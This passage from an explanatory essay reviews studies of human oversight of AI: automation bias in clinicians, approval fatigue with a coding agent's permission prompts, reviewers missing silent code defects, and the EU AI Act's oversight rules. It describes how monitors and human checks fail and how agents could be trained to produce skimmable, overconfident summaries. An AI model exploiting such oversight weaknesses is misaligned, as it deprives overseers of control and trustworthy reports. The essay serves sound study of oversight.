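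A study of mammograms supports the same conclusion. Sánchez describes how 27 radiologists saw ten correct suggestions from what they thought was a new AI product, followed by 40 more, of which 12 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. This study also compares good advice with bad rather than with no advice, but an inexperienced radiologist working alone would presumably rate more than a fifth of mammograms correctly.

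Researchers can test for automation bias by recording a clinician's judgment before and after the clinician sees the AI's answer, as *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends. A change from a right answer to a wrong one is much better evidence of this bias than a low score.

### A traffic light for bad advice

In a second trial, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried to make doctors more sceptical of answers that were likely to be wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* again used six cases, three of them with deliberate errors, and 72 doctors who had completed AI training. Half the doctors saw only ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. The other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. This rating was the average of ratings from three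 other language models.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that the doctors with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (interval 1.4 to 13.9), which is a useful improvement. The cues were more than a nudge, though, because a red light next to a wrong diagnosis gives doctors new information about it. The trial was therefore partly a test of using machines to check a machine. This kind of checking will work less well for mistakes that all the models share, and errors that researchers insert on purpose may be easier for other models to detect than the ones a model makes by itself.

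### An AI that got steadily worse

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, came closer to the monitoring problem by making an AI fail partway through. Forty-eight participants in Germany, 18 of them final-year medical students, listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal, with a simulated AI system giving its own classification. The researchers told participants that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but they set it to be right in 90% of the first ten cases, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last block, they also paired the audio with a picture of a different heart sound recording as an extra clue that the system had malfunctioned.

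Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. They still corrected many of the AI's errors, since following it throughout the last block would have given them 0%. But in the last three blocks, people who had also classified the sounds without AI were more accurate alone than participants were with it. Afterwards, only 12.5% of participants mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and only 37.5% did so when the researchers asked directly about changes.

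Half the participants had to classify each sound before seeing the AI's answer. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing, and it is meant to stop people from adopting the machine's view. But in the last block these participants scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With 24 people in each group and widely varying scores, the difference in that one block could easily be chance, so the result is better evidence that forcing failed to help than that it did harm.

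The forced group also provides the before-and-after comparison that Qazi's first trial lacked. When there are only two possible answers and the AI is always wrong, its answer differs from a person's only when the person is right. So every time someone in the last block switched to the AI's answer, they gave up a correct one.

Deferring to the AI may have been reasonable, though. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time and believes that the AI is right 96% of the time and that their mistakes are unrelated. In 1,000 cases, the doctor would expect 192 disagreements in which only the AI was right and 32 in which only the doctor was right, so a doctor who believed the 96% figure would do well to defer. The researchers' false reassurance caused part of the problem.

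By the same calculation, that doctor would expect to disagree with the AI in about two cases out of ten, but would disagree in about eight out of ten in the last block. Participants could have noticed this difference. Their confidence in their own answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI did, even though their unaided accuracy held steady, which suggests that many participants took the disagreements as a sign that they were doing badly.

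The AI broke down much faster than most real systems would, and always in the same order, so tiredness may explain some of the decline. Other research gives cognitive forcing more support. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which doctors deferred to an AI more when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view.

Doctors may also rely on AI less in ordinary practice than in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors with and without a chatbot's help, which is evidence against wholesale copying of the chatbot's output. But the trial included no planted errors, so it can't show whether the doctors would have caught them.

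### When two are better than one

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the pair did better than the person alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

Across the experiments, a person and an AI working together tended to do better than either alone when the person was the better judge, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was. In one experiment on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. In another on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. Pairs also did worse on decisions than on creating things such as text, though few of the experiments involved creating anything.

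A person who is worse than the AI overall can still improve on it, but only if they know when to overrule it. If the AI is right 90% of the time and the person 80%, with unrelated mistakes, the AI is right in 18 of every 26 disagreements and the person in eight. Overruling the AI in only those eight would raise the pair's accuracy to 98%, while overruling it in every disagreement would lower accuracy to 80%. In the 2024 trial of medical diagnosis, doctors with a language model scored 76%, hardly better than the 74% of doctors without it, though the model alone scored 16 points higher than doctors without it.

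Most of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected predate today's language models. As models improve, they will outperform people alone at more tasks, and on this evidence more human-AI pairs will do worse than the AI by itself. That weakens the case for having a person approve routine decisions. It is less relevant to keeping someone to catch a sudden breakdown, because average accuracy in normal conditions doesn't measure how well people do that. In the heart-sound experiment, people made the AI's results worse while it worked well, but much better once it failed.

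### Approval fatigue

Many agents ask permission before doing something that could cause damage. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, was designed to ask before running a command or changing a file. A busy agent can ask dozens of times in an afternoon, and people begin to approve requests without reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue".

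Users approved 93% of Claude Code's requests, according to an Anthropic figure in Flowhat's *Why Anthropic added auto mode to Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests were probably fine, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users had stopped reading them. To find out whether they had, researchers need to know how many of the bad requests users refused.

In Anthropic's tests, people were a weak safeguard against disguised dangerous commands, catching them only 13.6% of the time. Auto mode, in which a separate program checks the agent's actions and lets safe ones go ahead, caught 89%. In real use, Anthropic found serious unintended harm in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. The company was promoting auto mode when it published these figures, and people may choose manual approval for riskier work, so the second comparison is weaker than the first.

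Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that 62% of users had at some point bypassed the agent's permission requests or told it not to ask again about commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests turned off.

Some of the rise in automatic approval among experienced users may be a sensible change of method. Blockchain News reports that, in an Anthropic study, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people with 750 sessions behind them. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They may have stopped reading every request and started watching for signs of trouble, though the interruption rate doesn't measure how much trouble they missed. Anthropic also cautions, in a text reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring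 AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that some people may just have changed the default settings to suit themselves.

### Code that looked fine

People can also read an agent's work carefully and still miss the mistake. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short Python programming tasks with an agent that wrote the code. In two tasks the code was correct. In two it had an obvious defect, which made an automatic check fail and display a comment about the problem. In the other two it had a silent defect, which broke one of the requirements but passed the check. The researchers had warned participants that the check covered only basic functions.

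In one task, the program had to add up a customer's approved charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again would not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. When they failed, they usually thought they had succeeded: in 34 of the 43 failures they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. The researchers traced how far participants got in each task:

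| What the participant did | Tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the automatic check | 65 |
| Tested a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, such as reading through the code.

Unlike the operator in Tempe, these people were looking, and they did some extra checking in more than nine tasks out of ten. They most often failed because they didn't know what to check. Knowing the subject seems to have helped, since beginners fixed 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though one group had only six people and the other seven. Experience with agents made no detectable difference.

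An obvious defect may have made people more alert, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after an obvious one, but one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so it is suggestive at best, but it fits the evidence that people relax when a machine works.

The 39% figure isn't a good estimate for professional programmers, because the defects were deliberate, the rate ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, and at least one participant said the stakes felt too low to justify much effort.

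### Do agents wear down the people overseeing them?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that oversight of agents gets worse the more people do it. Their case runs roughly as follows:

1. The user has to get their own work done while also judging whether each of the agent's steps is safe.
2. The agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can read them.
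3. People therefore use shortcuts, such as assuming that code is right because it passes its tests.
4. Because the agent does the work, people lose the skills they need to judge it.
5. If developers then train agents on what people approve, tired overseers will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, which makes the next agent harder to oversee.

The experiment with silent defects supports the third step, and anyone who has used a coding agent will recognise the first two. The fourth is less certain. Much of the evidence for it concerns people who use AI to do a task, not people who check its work, and the colonoscopy studies conflict on whether doctors lose skill. Checking can improve with practice. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after the first three tasks, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Some of that gain may come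 from familiarity with the set-up, but participants don't seem to have got worse over time. But most people who approve an agent's requests never learn which approvals were mistakes, so they don't get the same chance to improve.

Mitchell and colleagues present the fifth step as a potential loop but don't show that it has happened. The loop is plausible wherever developers count an approval as a success. Developers could reduce the risk by independently checking a sample of approvals.

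To protect overseers, Mitchell and colleagues propose that developers and employers combine several measures, including:

- having people record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation
- asking them, before a serious decision, what evidence would change their mind
- letting the agent finish a unit of work and then showing all the changes together
- leaving whatever needs no judgement to automatic checks
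- planting known errors, and giving people a break or retraining if they miss them
- requiring breaks, rotating people between tasks and having them regularly work without AI
- keeping the reviewer's job separate from that of anyone who benefits from an approval.

The first of these, cognitive forcing, did not help the people listening to heart sounds. Planted errors look more promising. Airports already plant false weapons, and planting errors is much safer with an AI agent than in a car, because the system can cancel a fake request to delete a database after somebody approves it. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking whether people spend less time on each review, but they acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that employers could misuse the data.

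### Asking about fewer things

Another approach is to ask people only about the few actions that are serious and hard to undo, such as deleting a customer database, transferring money or publishing private files. The agent could do everything else within limits set in advance. One of the proposals from Mitchell and colleagues, "bounded autonomy", is a version of this, so the disagreement is mainly about how much of the problem it solves.

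The main advantage of giving people fewer requests to review is that they have more time for each. Someone with half an hour a day can spend 18 seconds on each of 100 requests, or six minutes on each of five. Participants who caught a silent defect spent nearly 11 minutes on the task, compared with about six for those who missed it, although some of the extra time probably went on fixing the code. If most of the harmless requests are filtered out, dangerous ones also make up a larger share of the rest, which should reduce the prevalence effect.

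In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred concentrating on borderline cases or on the AI's known weaknesses. The workshops collected opinions and did not test which approach caught more errors.

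It is hard to decide beforehand which actions are serious. An agent can do a lot of damage through small steps that each look harmless, for example by making a slightly wrong assumption early on and building a week's work on it. A rule that requires approval for deletions and payments wouldn't catch a silent defect in billing code. Guarding against gradual harm also takes automatic tests, backups that make more actions reversible, and a proper review before the finished work goes into use. With those safeguards, asking people only about serious actions seems a better use of their attention than asking about everything. As with Waymo's remote assistance, though, the machine won't ask for help with a problem it hasn't detected.

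### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for "high-risk" systems. These include many used in medical devices, hiring, credit scoring, education, policing and border control. An ordinary coding agent isn't high-risk merely because it can delete files. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

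- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely.

For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, at least two competent people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control. Article 26 also requires whoever uses a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

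The Act, as passed in 2024, set these rules to take effect in August 2026 for most high-risk uses and in August 2027 for AI in products that already need safety approval. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than December 2027 and August 2028, respectively.

Asking overseers to be aware of automation bias is a weak protection on its own, since training and instructions haven't prevented it. The Act also leaves open how overseers should stay competent when AI does the routine work, as Gan and Gan (2026) point out in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*. They mathematically modelled an organisation that uses both people and an automatic checker to find errors. In their example, a better checker raised detection from 86.8% to 99.3% while it worked. But the organisation then saw no reason to keep its staff practised at finding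 errors, and when the checker first failed they caught only 21.5% of them, compared with 75% in the organisation with the worse checker. These numbers are illustrative, not measured, but the mechanism they illustrate is essentially Bainbridge's.

### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green (not the Green who wrote about the Tempe crash) studies how governments use algorithms, and he thinks such rules can make matters worse. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies ask. He also argued that requiring oversight then helps to justify flawed systems. An agency can introduce a dubious algorithm because a person will have the final say, and blame that person when the algorithm goes wrong, as in Elish's moral crumple zone.

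Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to show that the algorithm is suitable for the decision at all and to produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review the agency's case before the system went into use.

His first objection is a little too strong as a general claim. When the heart-sound AI had failed completely, people still corrected more than half the cases, and they may catch more when they have time, knowledge and something specific to look for. Article 14 also requires oversight to be effective, so formal sign-off isn't enough. But a regulator can't tell from a job description whether oversight is effective, and Green's demand for evidence would address this. A hospital that planned to rely on its doctors to notice a failing classifier would have to test whether they do, for instance by giving them some wrong answers during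 a trial.
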